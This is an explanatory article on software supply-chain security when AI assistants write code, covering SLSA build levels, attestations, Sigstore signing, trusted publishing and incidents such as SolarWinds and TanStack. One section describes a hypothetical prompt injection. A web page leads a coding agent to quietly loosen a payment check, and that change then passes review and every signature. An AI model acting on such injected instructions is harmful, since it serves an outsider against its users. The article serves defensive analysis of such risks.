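# Software supply-chain integrity when AI assistants write code: provenance, attestation and verification

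## How code reaches production and what is checked on the way

A software supply chain is the sequence of steps that turns source code into a program people install or run. Other people own most of any modern chain, because an application usually combines its developers' own files with many external packages. Supply-chain integrity means protecting those steps against tampering. In practice, organisations do this by checking code at boundaries, the points where it enters something they control and they can still refuse it. An ordinary project has six boundaries: commit, merge, build, publication, installation and deployment.

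Much of the field's vocabulary comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that grades how well a project protects its builds and source. Engineers designed most of these checks when people wrote the code. AI assistants (AI systems that write or change code) now produce a large part of it, and many are agents that also run commands on their own.

### Hashes and signatures

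Nearly every check relies on two pieces of cryptography. The first is a cryptographic hash function, which computes a short, fixed-length number, called a hash or digest, from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one character produces a completely different one, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who has the correct hash from a trusted source can therefore download the file from anywhere, compute its hash, and check that the two match.

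A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing combines the private key with the file's hash, and anyone with the file and the public key can check that the signature matches both. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not show whether that person had read the file or had stolen the key. An attestation is a signed, machine-readable claim about a file or a version of the source, such as which machine built it.

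### One change, from request to running service

Suppose a developer at a payments company asks an agent to make the company's software retry a request when the network times out. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. A program around the language model sends it the task, and the model replies with requests to use tools, for example to read a file, run the tests or search the web. The program carries out these requests, sometimes after asking the developer's permission, and sends the results back to the model. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. The agent also takes in much that the developer never typed, including existing code, error messages, web pages and "guidance files" such as AGENTS.md, which projects keep alongside their code so that agents load them automatically. There is no boundary on this part of the path,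 and the developer may approve each action or none.

The first boundary is the commit. A repository stores a project's files and their history, and a commit is one step in that history. It contains a snapshot of the files, an author's name, a message and the hash of the previous commit. Because of that hash, nobody can alter an old commit without changing the hash of every later one. The developer controls this point, or the agent does if the developer has let it commit. Checks here are light, perhaps a scan for passwords left in the code. Git, the dominant version-control system, accepts whatever author name the user's machine supplies, which is one reason some organisations require signed commits.

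Developers commit changes to a branch, a line of development separate from the main one. To bring those changes into the main branch, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal that shows them line by line and invites comment. The repository's owners decide what a merge requires, usually approval from one or two other people and a pass from continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests each proposed change. SLSA's catalogue of past attacks includes two that bypassed such checks in different ways. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, a contractor with access to the repository pushed a commit that redirected funds to themself, which a second reviewer could have caught. In the other case, attackers broke into the PHP language project's git server and inserted two commits directly.

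Exceptions to review are another weak spot. SLSA describes a project that waives review for documentation, defined as any file ending in .md, and an attacker who exploits this by disguising an executable as help.md. Such a waiver has become more dangerous now that coding agents take instructions from files such as AGENTS.md, because it allows those instructions to be changed without review.

After the merge, a build platform fetches the source and its dependencies, the third-party packages the program needs, and turns them into an artifact that others can install or run. The platform's operator controls the machinery, and the project defines the build steps. A carefully configured build checks each dependency against a previously recorded hash. The platform may also sign build provenance, an attestation that identifies the builder, the source and the build parameters.

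Many builds also produce a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside the artifact, which buyers use to look for known vulnerabilities and licence problems. SLSA compares it to the ingredient label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label credible. In the event-stream incident, an attacker who controlled an innocuous dependency published a malicious version with no corresponding change in its source code. An accurate bill of materials for an affected application would have listed the package's correct name and version without showing that it contained malicious code.

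Publication puts the artifact where others can find it. A package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, maps a package's name to particular files, and publishing a new version changes that mapping. The registry's operator controls this step and traditionally checks only whether the uploader holds a valid credential for the name. In the attack on Codecov, a code-testing company, attackers used leaked credentials to place a malicious file in the storage from which users downloaded directly. Under SLSA's proposed remedy, the registry would reject any package that did not come from the project's canonical repository.

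At installation, the consumer's package tool compares the downloaded file's hash with the one the registry lists. This detects files altered by a dishonest mirror, but it doesn't protect a user who requested the wrong package. "Typosquatting" exploits this gap by giving a malicious package a name similar to a popular one, so that people choose it by mistake. One attacker did this with a name close to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool.

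Whoever runs the service controls deployment, the last stage. In SLSA's example of a small team, the security staff keep a database of each package's expected provenance, and the machines in the cluster check packages against it before running them. This is an admission policy, a rule for deciding from the evidence whether code may cross a boundary between stages. Organisations can apply one at any boundary, though many have a strict one only at deployment.

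| Boundary | What the usual check establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The submitter has access to the repository | The author wants everything the change does |
| Merge | The required people approved and the tests passed | The reviewers understood the change |
| Build | The build used the merged source and the chosen dependencies | The merged source is what the owners wanted |
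| Publication | The uploader may publish under this name | The file came out of the proper build |
| Installation | The file is the one the registry lists | The registry lists the right file, and the user chose the right name |
| Deployment | The artifact came from an approved builder | The source and dependencies were sound |

Most of these checks depend on an earlier step having been sound. Build provenance removes one weakness, because a registry can examine how a file was built instead of relying on the uploader's password. The commit is the first step, so checks there have no earlier one to depend on.

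### What "verified" can mean

A "verified" label on a package may refer to integrity, origin or intent, and users tend to assume it means all three. Integrity means the file is the same one that somebody vouched for, which a hash can check. Origin means the source, builder and publisher behind the file, which signatures and provenance can establish to the extent that the keys and build platform are trustworthy. Intent, which most users care about most, means the software does what its owners meant it to do. No calculation on the file can establish this. People judge it by reading and testing the software, and a signature can then record that they did so.

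SLSA draws these distinctions differently. Its "source integrity" requires that a revision represent the producer's intent, that the expected process was followed, and that nobody modified the revision after acceptance. Software can check the last two against records, but it can only infer intent from the process. The SushiSwap commit shows how misleading that inference can be, since the file was intact and came from an authorised contributor.

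The attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, came to light in December 2020 and remains the standard case of tampering inside a build. The attackers compromised the company's build platform and installed an implant that, in SLSA's summary, "injected malicious behavior during each build". Reviewing the source repository would not have revealed the malicious code, because it was added after the source left the repository. SolarWinds then signed the finished updates with its own key. Customers' machines accepted them because the signature correctly showed that the files were unaltered and published by SolarWinds, but they were not what the company meant to ship. SLSA's answer is to harden the build platform so that an attacker has great difficulty forging provenance or influencing a build from outside. This restores the link between the artifact and its source,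 so the artifact is exactly as trustworthy as the source.

### How much code assistants write

GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). They made up over 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. Pull requests are proposed changes, so owners may reject them, or people may rewrite them before merging.

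Figures from AI laboratories come closer to measuring finished code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, counting lines that reached production. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75% in April, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn. Both companies sell coding assistants and adopted them early, so neither figure represents the industry.

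Independent researchers have to infer the use of AI from the traces it leaves. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for agents' configuration files, co-author lines and similar marks, and estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Many of those projects may use an agent only occasionally. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, examined about 24,000 commits to 15 critical infrastructure projects from the first half of 2026 and could prove machine authorship for less than 1%. RedMonk stresses that its count can only be too low. One reason, which Robbes and colleagues explain, is that a developer can switch off every mark that an agent leaves in a commit. A low count is therefore weak evidence that people wrote the rest, and an organisation that wants stricter checks for AI-written changes cannot rely on the commits to identify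 them.

Volume matters to a defender as much as share. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks like a peak rather than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on the 9th. Even 17,000 a day is nearly seven times the May rate.

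### Where the checks begin

SLSA defines source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons", and adds that "we do not trace the provenance back any further". This is a reasonable place to stop for human authors, because nobody can produce a signed account of everything a programmer read before writing the code, and the programmer can at least answer for the result. But an assistant's output depends on material that outsiders may have written, and that material affects the code before the point where SLSA starts tracing provenance.

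In another version of the payments change, the agent looks up how the network library behaves and opens a web page containing text that someone placed there to direct it, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent's change retries failed requests but also quietly loosens a check on where payments may go. The developer sees the tests pass and signs the commit, and a colleague approves it after a quick look. The build platform accurately records which source it used, the registry accepts the upload, and every hash matches at installation and deployment. The signatures are all valid and the attestations are all true, but the assistant has served an outsider's aim and produced a result that no one at the company intended.

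The older model does not trust authors completely. SLSA's list of threats includes an adversary who submits a harmful change through the official process, and its main defence is review by a second person. A manipulated assistant fits that description fairly well, so the same defence applies. But much now depends on this review, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. The company also has Claude read each proposed change before it merges. After testing this reviewer on older code, it concluded that Claude would have stopped about a third of the bugs that led to incidents on claude.ai. This helps, but those bugs were mistakes, and a change designed to escape notice should be harder to catch.

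The developer's honesty makes the problem worse, because some supply-chain controls work partly by deterrence. SLSA, for example, mentions employees who would risk dismissal if they evaded controls. The developer in this example has evaded none and would vouch for the change in good faith. Better signatures later in the chain would only make the record of the developer's approval more secure. Evidence of manipulation has to come from the change itself or from what the assistant read, loaded or learned before the commit.

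## How a build attestation is made and verified

When the payments company's build platform signs provenance for a new release, the record traces the release back to a commit and no further. How much it shows about the steps after the commit depends on how the platform made the record and which fields the recipient checks against values it already knows.

### Inside the file

A build attestation is a short text file with three layers. The outermost is a signed envelope in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). It holds a payload, a label for the payload's type, and one or more signatures. The signature covers more than the payload. If t is the type, p the payload and |x| the length of x in bytes, then according to Sigstore's *package dsse* the signer signs these items, with a single space between them:

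`"DSSEv1"  |t|  t  |p|  p`

For a payload of 1,200 bytes, the signed text begins `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1200`, followed by the payload. Because the signature covers the type, nobody can take a message signed as one kind of document and present it as another. The lengths fix where the type ends and the payload begins, so two different combinations of type and payload can never produce the same signed text.

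Inside the envelope is a statement in the format of in-toto, an open framework for describing the steps of a supply chain. The statement ties a claim to particular files. The claim itself, called the predicate, is the innermost layer, and for build provenance SLSA defines its format. A shortened statement for the payments company's client library might look like this, with the hashes cut and plain names in place of the web addresses that the real format uses as identifiers:

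```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "payments-client-2.4.0.tgz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "BuildCo workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "acme/payments-client",
        "ref": "main",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
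      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "acme/payments-client@main",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "4b7e..." }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "BuildCo hosted" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "run-81734" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `subject` identifies the artifact. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* requires matching by hash alone and makes the name an optional label, so renaming a malicious file to `payments-client-2.4.0.tgz` does not make it match. A subject may list hashes from several algorithms, and one match is enough, so the recipient has to decide which algorithms to accept. Accepting MD5 would remove most of the protection, because attackers can construct two files with the same MD5 hash.

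`externalParameters` holds the values set by whoever started the build, here the repository, the branch and the workflow file that lists the build steps. SLSA treats these values as untrusted and requires recipients to check them. The platform's own settings can go in `internalParameters`, which recipients don't need to check because they already trust the platform. `buildType` identifies the template that defines what the parameters mean.

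SLSA advises platforms to keep the external parameters few and simple. A list of shell commands would change with every build, and nobody would know what it should contain, so the commands belong in a file in the repository, where a check on the repository also covers them. This makes verification practical, but it also means that a coding agent can edit the build instructions.

`resolvedDependencies` lists what the build fetched. Its most useful entry is usually the exact commit that "main" referred to at the time of the fetch. The list can be incomplete even at SLSA's highest build level, so the build may have used packages that aren't listed.

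The most important field is `builder.id`, which represents everything the recipient must trust to run the build faithfully and record it correctly, including the hardware and the people who operate the service. A platform that runs some jobs on its own machines and others on customers' machines may need more than one `builder.id`, because recipients may trust the platform's machines but not the customers'.

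No standard field records who or what wrote commit 4b7e. Vendors can add their own fields to the format, and SLSA gives the example of a field that records whether anyone reviewed the code. But an ordinary verifier (the program that checks an attestation) ignores fields it doesn't recognise.

### Signing without a stored key

A project that signs its releases in the traditional way keeps one private key for years and has to protect it from loss and theft throughout. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, replaces that key with one that exists for minutes. People call this "keyless" signing, although there is a key and the job simply never stores it. Among the adopters that Sigstore lists are the package manager Homebrew (May 2024), PyPI (November 2024) and the Java registry Maven Central (January 2025). Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* and Sigstore's *Security model* together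 describe the sequence:

1. The build job asks its platform for an identity token, a short-lived credential that the platform signs. The token identifies the workflow that is running and the repository it belongs to.
2. Signing software in the job generates a key pair in memory. The private key never reaches the disk, and Sigstore's servers never receive it.
3. The software sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the token's subject field with the private key, to prove that it holds that key.
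4. Fulcio downloads the platform's public keys and uses them to check the token. It then checks the proof from step 3.
5. Fulcio issues a certificate that binds the public key to the identity in the token and names the platform that vouched for it. Before handing the certificate over, Fulcio enters it in a public log of certificates.
6. The job signs the attestation with its private key.
7. The software sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which records them with a signed time. The job can now discard the private key.

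The certificate is valid for only 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, but a customer may install the package years later. The customer only needs evidence that the job signed during those 10 minutes, which the time recorded in the log entry provides. A thief who recovered the private key the next day could still make signatures with it, but an accurate log entry would show that they were made after the certificate expired.

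That argument holds only if the recorded time is correct. Sigstore concedes that Rekor's operator could fake a time, more easily over short periods than over long ones, and has the log sign its timestamps to preserve them as evidence. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a redesigned log that takes the time from a separate timestamp service and no longer stores attestations, so publishers have to keep them alongside the artifact. Sigstore had planned to make this version the default but now intends to stay with the original for the foreseeable future, partly because a coming change to quantum-resistant cryptography will disrupt users' software anyway.

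Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity. It cannot distinguish a token requested by the release script from one requested by other code running in the same job. A keyless signature therefore shows which job the signer ran in, and the job's owners have to control what else runs there.

### What outsiders can learn from the log

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Altering any old entry would change the root. To prove that one entry is among a million, the log supplies about 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), from which anyone can recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added and nothing removed.

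Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* describes a tool that checks this consistency and also searches for uses of a particular identity. The identity search matters more to most maintainers. Trail of Bits, a security firm that helped develop the tool, gives an example in *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) of a Python maintainer who watches for entries under their repository's identity. If an attacker hijacks the release process, the maintainer is notified of a signature made in the project's name. The attacker may be able to hide traces in build logs and release pages, but cannot remove the entry from Rekor.

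Rekor records malicious releases just as it records good ones, so the log doesn't prevent them. It helps only if somebody monitors it, and Sigstore leaves that to users. When Trail of Bits wrote in December 2025, a hosted service to alert subscribers was still only a proposal, so each project had to run its own monitor. Monitoring would also have done little for the payments company, because the monitor would have reported one release, from the usual workflow, on the day the team expected it.

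### Trusted publishing

A build job can use the same kind of identity token to upload its package. Under trusted publishing, a maintainer registers a particular workflow with the package registry, and the job then presents a token instead of a stored password or key. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that PyPI first checks the platform's signature on the token, then compares the token's claims (the facts stated in it) with every registered publisher. If PyPI finds a match, it returns an upload credential that works for 15 minutes and covers every project that has registered the same publisher.

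For workflows on GitHub, the maintainer gives npm the account, the repository, the workflow's filename and, optionally, a deployment environment. These details matter because a platform issues tokens to all its customers. In guidance for registries, Seth Michael Larson of the Python Software Foundation warns against relying on the generic claims alone (the subject, the issuer and the intended recipient), since on many platforms these don't identify the publisher well enough. The intended recipient specifies which service a token is for, so a job that both signs and publishes requests one token for Sigstore and another for the registry.

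The registry makes its check once, at upload, and a customer who later downloads the file must trust that it happened. An attestation gives the customer evidence to examine. Registries now tend to combine the check with attestations. PyPI requires the identity that signs a project's attestations to match one of the project's trusted publishers. npm has automatically generated provenance for uploads from trusted publishers since July 2025, when GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced the feature. npm does this only if both the package and its repository are public, and a maintainer can turn it off with one setting.

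npm at first allowed one trusted publisher per package. Some maintainers consequently kept a long-lived token for releases that took another route, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges. The limit is now 10 publishers. This removes a reason for keeping old credentials, though every added publisher is one more workflow that can release the package. PyPI advises maintainers to guard such workflows as they would an upload key, because a weakness in the workflow can be as damaging as a stolen one.

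### The verification procedure

Before any package arrives, a verifier needs a list of trusted builders and a set of expectations for each package name. SLSA's *Build* describes the list as a map from each pair of signer and `builder.id` to the highest SLSA level at which the verifier trusts that pair. One list usually serves for all packages. The most important expectation is which repository the package should come from.

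A verifier's expectations can come from several sources. The verifier may accept the first version it receives and raise an alert when a later one differs, which is easy but gives no protection if the first version was bad. The producer may instead declare the expectations, preferably under a rule that no one person can change them alone. In Go, a package's name is the location of its repository, so there is little need to set expectations separately.

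Given a file, its attestation and the package name that the user asked for, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the file's SHA-256 hash.
2. Check that the certificate comes from Fulcio, that the signature on the envelope matches the certificate's key, and that the log entry is genuine and dated within the certificate's 10 minutes.
3. Check that the payload is an in-toto statement containing SLSA provenance, and that its subject includes the hash from step 1.
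4. Look up the signer and the `builder.id` together in the list of trusted builders. Reject the file if the pair is missing or its level is too low.
5. Compare the repository, the build type and every external parameter with the expectations for this package name. Reject the file if anything differs or if there is a parameter that the verifier doesn't recognise.
6. Where practical, repeat the procedure for the file's dependencies.

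Step 5 is useless without step 4, because the repository name in the statement is only text that the signer supplied. SLSA's own version of step 4 is more lenient and assigns the file level 1, the lowest level with any provenance, when the pair is missing. The step therefore adds very little if a policy requires nothing higher.

A registry can run these checks at upload, which protects all its users. Customers who run them again at installation are also protected if an attacker has broken into the registry. SLSA's third option is an independent monitor that publishes its results, which protects only the people who act on them.

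### One file that passes and two that fail

Suppose the verifier expects payments-client to be built from the main branch of acme/payments-client, through release.yml, on BuildCo's hosted machines. It accepts a certificate as evidence about those machines only if BuildCo issued the underlying identity token. The verifier receives three files, each labelled version 2.4.0.

| | Real release | Built from a copy | Built on a laptop |
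|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matches the subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signature and log entry are valid | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who issued the identity token | BuildCo | BuildCo | An email provider |
| Builder named in the statement | BuildCo hosted | BuildCo hosted | BuildCo hosted (false) |
| Repository named in the statement | acme/payments-client | mallory/payments-client | acme/payments-client (false) |
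| Result | Accept | Reject at step 5 | Reject at step 4 |

The real release passes because every value matches what the verifier already had. Its hash, 9f2c..., appears in the attestation's subject, BuildCo vouched for the job, and the repository, branch and workflow are the expected ones.

For the second file, an attacker copied the public repository, added malicious code, ran the build on BuildCo and uploaded the result with a stolen password. Everything in the attestation is true, but the repository it names is the attacker's copy. The attacker could have made the job write the expected name into the statement, but the certificate would still have shown the copy's name, which Fulcio took from BuildCo's token. A careful verifier therefore checks both the statement and the certificate against the expected values.

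The third attacker built the file on a laptop instead of on BuildCo, wrote a statement containing the expected values, and signed it after logging in with an ordinary email account. The first three steps succeed. Step 4 fails because the signer is an email address and the claimed builder is BuildCo, a pair that isn't on the verifier's list. SLSA gives a similar rule for real platforms, under which GitHub may sign for builds on GitHub Actions, its own build service, but not for builds on Google's. An honest maintainer's laptop build would also fail, and should, because the recipient can't tell it from the attacker's.

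### Why a valid attestation proves so little by itself

A customer who stopped after step 3 would have installed all three files. Steps 1 to 3 show that somebody signed a statement about this exact file at a known time. The signer may well be the attacker, because Fulcio issues free certificates to anyone with an email address, and producing a valid attestation for a malicious file takes a few minutes. Only the comparison with values the customer obtained elsewhere distinguishes the three files.

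A rule that checks attestations when they are present but accepts packages without them is weaker still, because an attacker can leave the attestation out. The expectations for a package should include whether it has provenance. If earlier versions had it and the new one does not, users should find out why before installing the new version.

Even the full procedure has a limit, as an attack on the JavaScript project TanStack showed in May 2026. The attackers ran their own code inside the project's real release workflow. SLSA reports that the attestations on the 84 malicious files named the correct builder, repository and workflow, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

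The payments company's altered release would also pass, but for a different reason. SLSA's expectations are meant to stop an adversary who can start builds and upload packages but cannot write to the source repository. The manipulated agent had already put the outsider's change in that repository.

### Verification summaries

Fully verifying an application with hundreds of dependencies is a lot of work, because each dependency has its own attestations and expectations. A verification summary lets somebody else do this work. A verifier checks an artifact and its attestations against a policy, then signs a short statement of the result. The summary uses the same envelope and in-toto statement format as build provenance, but with a different predicate. It lists the verifier, the policy, the address from which customers should fetch the artifact, the result ("PASSED" or "FAILED") and the SLSA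 levels reached.

Anyone the customer trusts can issue a verification summary, including a registry or a company's own security team. Gradle, which makes build tools, has a commercial product that issues them, which it documents in *Verification Summary Predicate*. Oracle publishes summaries for the files of its Graal Development Kit, generated with a tool called Macaron. According to Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations*, the kit's team has to keep the details of its build pipeline confidential, and the summary lets customers confirm that a check took place without seeing those details.

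SLSA still requires the customer to confirm the signature, the file's hash, the type of statement, the verifier's identity, the address, the "PASSED" result and the level. Checking the address prevents someone from using a summary outside its purpose, for example by presenting approval of a test build as approval of the production release.

A customer who sees only the summary doesn't learn the repository, the builder or the parameters, so they can't apply a stricter rule than the verifier did. If the verifier's policy permits two repositories, for example, the customer can't tell which one the file came from. The summary must give the policy's address, but the policy's hash is only recommended, and without it someone could later change the text at that address unnoticed. Macaron's format, described in Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, is better in this respect because it includes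 the policy itself, although its list of SLSA levels is empty.

Dependencies also become harder to judge. A summary can report how many of them reached each level. In SLSA's example, five are at level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1, so the customer learns that one dependency is weak but not which one.

The loss is most serious after an incident. Suppose BuildCo discovers that intruders controlled some of its machines for a week in March. A customer with the original provenance can search it for BuildCo's `builder.id` and those dates, and have a list of suspect packages within minutes. A customer with only summaries has to ask the verifier, because a summary need not list the attestations behind it or even the time of the check. If the intruders had also compromised the verifier, the summaries would be no help, because SLSA's format doesn't protect against that.

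A company that issues summaries for its own use can avoid most of this loss by storing the original attestations and recording their hashes in each summary. Its deployment machines can then check the summary, and its investigators can still read the originals. The loss is harder to avoid between companies, because the supplier may have issued a summary specifically to withhold the details.

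## What a build platform must guarantee, and what independent rebuilding adds

A verifier that accepts a `builder.id` trusts the platform behind it to run builds faithfully and describe them accurately. SLSA's build levels grade how far a platform deserves that trust. A customer who does not want to depend on one platform can use independent rebuilding, in which someone else builds the same source and compares the result.

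### The three build levels

At build level 1, SLSA requires only that the build platform automatically generate provenance, a record of who built the package, by what process and from what main input. The record may be incomplete or unsigned, so forging it is trivial. It still catches mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository.

SLSA Level 2 requires a hosted build service that generates and signs the provenance. If anyone alters the built file afterwards, its hash no longer matches the one in the signed provenance. An attacker who registers an impostor package also cannot produce provenance that names the genuine repository. According to SLSA, forging provenance at this level takes a deliberate attack, but that attack may be easy.

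Level 3 adds protection against tampering while the build is running. SLSA recommends it for most software releases and warns that existing platforms usually need significant changes to reach it. SLSA sets out the isolation it demands as three prohibitions:

- A build must not be able to insert false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
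- A build must not be able to persist, or influence the environment of a later build.

A build cache stores downloaded packages and intermediate files so that later builds don't have to fetch or make them again. Suppose the payments company's platform tests a stranger's pull request in one job and builds releases in another, and both jobs share a cache. If the stranger's job can save an altered copy of the network library, the release job may later load it. The release then contains code that appears in no commit, even though its provenance names the correct commit. SLSA's preferred remedy is to derive each cache entry's key from all its inputs, including indirect ones, so that a build loads an entry only if its own inputs are the same.

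The rule about secrets matters because a build runs much code that the project's developers did not write, including the installation scripts of its dependencies. If that code can read the signing key, it can sign any statement. A level 3 platform therefore keeps the key in a separate control system, which monitors the job from outside and generates or verifies every field in the provenance.

### From trusting developers to trusting the platform

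At level 2, the platform signs the provenance, but each project controls the environment its build runs in. Anyone who can influence a project's build can therefore compromise it, and SLSA concludes that the customer is trusting each individual developer. If an application has 300 dependencies, the customer is trusting 300 sets of build instructions and will never read most of them.

At level 3 the customer trusts the platform instead. A developer can still write a careless or malicious build, but cannot make the provenance misdescribe it.

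According to SLSA, developers on GitHub currently reach level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains instead of writing their own. Customers then have far fewer people to trust, and those people can specialise in security. But whoever controls the shared workflow can affect every project that calls it.

Users must also still trust the platform's operator. SLSA has a separate Build Environment track that aims to let people validate the platform's core components and trace where they came from. The track exists because a hosted platform has many interconnected layers, which even a well-motivated operator finds hard to secure completely.

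### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 10 May 2026 an attacker forked its Router repository (made a personal copy, which anyone can do to propose changes), renamed the fork, and opened a pull request that looked harmless. The next day, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, 84 malicious package versions appeared on npm under TanStack's name, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*. Each of the 42 packages received two of them, according to GitLab's advisory. The attacker had not stolen an npm password, and no maintainer had merged the attacker's code.

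They succeeded by exploiting three weaknesses in sequence, which SLSA describes as follows:

1. **An over-privileged trigger.** TanStack had a workflow that measured the size of each proposed change. It ran on a GitHub trigger called `pull_request_target`, which gives a workflow the privileges of the main repository even when the pull request comes from a stranger's fork. The workflow ran code from the fork, so the attacker's code ran with those privileges. Security engineers call this a "pwn request".
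2. **A shared cache.** The attacker's code altered the store of downloaded packages and saved it under the key that the release workflow would later look up. GitHub shared the cache between the two workflows, so the next release loaded the altered store.
3. **A token within reach.** The release job had permission to request identity tokens. Malicious code from the cache read the token out of the job's memory and used it to publish directly to npm, bypassing the conditions that the workflow set for publishing.

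Maintainers triggered the release job by merging other people's unrelated pull requests. Reviewing those changes could not have revealed the malicious code, which was in the cache.

The stolen token came from TanStack's real release job on GitHub's machines, so the attestations were valid and everything in the provenance was accurate, including the branch.

Once installed, the packages searched developers' machines and build servers for credentials to cloud services, GitHub and npm. They also looked for other npm packages maintained by the victim and republished them with the same malware. The worm spread to more than 170 packages by SLSA's count, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* cites the security company Socket, which dates the wider campaign, "Mini Shai-Hulud", from 29 April and suspects a group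 called TeamPCP.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims. Malicious code ran on its build machines at 19:21, one minute after the first packages appeared, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company replaced the credentials it thought had leaked but missed one. Three days later an intruder used that credential to make a malicious commit and copy the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. The company reverted the intruder's changes. The security firm Mandiant investigated and found no evidence of tampering in the code that reaches users. To establish this, engineers reviewed 2,300 pull requests for unauthorised changes in one critical repository alone.

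### Had level 3 failed?

The malicious packages carried valid attestations, but the SLSA project said that several reports were wrong to describe them as level 3, SLSA's highest build level. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated from each other. The attack violated all three of the level 3 prohibitions, and a platform that enforced them would have stopped it at the cache.

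SLSA is right that its rules explicitly prohibit cache poisoning, and GitHub's shared cache clearly broke that rule. Anyone who counted these packages as level 3 overrated GitHub's ordinary build machines, which did not meet that level's requirements.

The reply is less reassuring as a defence of the level itself. A platform on which one build can poison another's cache is by definition not at level 3, so no cache-poisoning attack could ever be evidence against the level. Customers need to know which real platforms meet the rules, and the TanStack case showed that even people who write about supply-chain security could get this wrong. A company that required level 3 and graded its builders correctly would have rejected the malicious TanStack packages, but also every good package that had only npm's ordinary provenance.

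SLSA Build Level 3 would not have fixed the workflow that let a stranger's code run with the project's privileges. SLSA's build levels don't assess workflow triggers or permissions, and an attacker with those privileges can steal publishing credentials without tampering with a build.

### Packages from failed runs

Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", a warning sign that could be detected without new cryptography. The malware ran during the test stage and broke the tests, so each run stopped before its official publishing step. By then the malware had used the stolen token to publish the packages itself. A project whose workflow publishes only after the tests pass should never have a new version on npm from a failed run.

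Standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded, and the provenance format they read describes the build's inputs more fully than its outcome. SLSA suggests an alert for any publication from a failed run, and estimates that this could have cut hours from the time the packages were available. It would have sped up detection less, since outside researchers noticed the packages within about 20 minutes. But TanStack is popular and closely watched, and it learned of the attack from those researchers because its own monitoring had missed it. A less popular project might have waited much longer. According to InfoQ, TanStack acknowledged that the attack could have gone unnoticed far longer if the malware had not broken the tests. A more careful attacker will leave the run marked as a success, so the alert is worth having mainly because it is easy to add.

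### Later abuses of trusted publishing

Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that under trusted publishing, the workflow's identity is the credential. Attackers spent the summer of 2026 finding ways to control workflows.

On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 packages containing a credential-stealing worm in Red Hat's @redhat-cloud-services collection. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they used a compromised maintainer account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches and published from there. They never touched the main branch, which was protected. npm's trusted-publisher settings have no field for the branch, and the registry accepted the packages. A customer who compared the branch in the provenance with an expected value of "main" should have caught these packages.

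In July attackers took over packages belonging to AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) traced the compromise to another pwn request, which exposed the access token of the project's bot account. The attackers used the token to push commits to branches that trigger automatic publishing. The project's genuine release workflows then published the packages with valid provenance, although nobody had authorised the commits.

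The GHAPPIER attack in September took even less ingenuity. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports the findings of the security firm CloudSEK. On 9 September an attacker used the account of the maintainer of dforge-mcp, a package that runs the kind of server AI assistants use to reach outside tools. The attacker could already push to the main branch, and CloudSEK suspects this access came from malware on a developer's machine. The attacker changed three lines so that any push to main would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. The first malicious release failed and made the package impossible to install. The second remained the latest version for nearly 36 minutes and contained GHAPPIER, a loader that eventually gave the attacker remote control of the machine it ran on.

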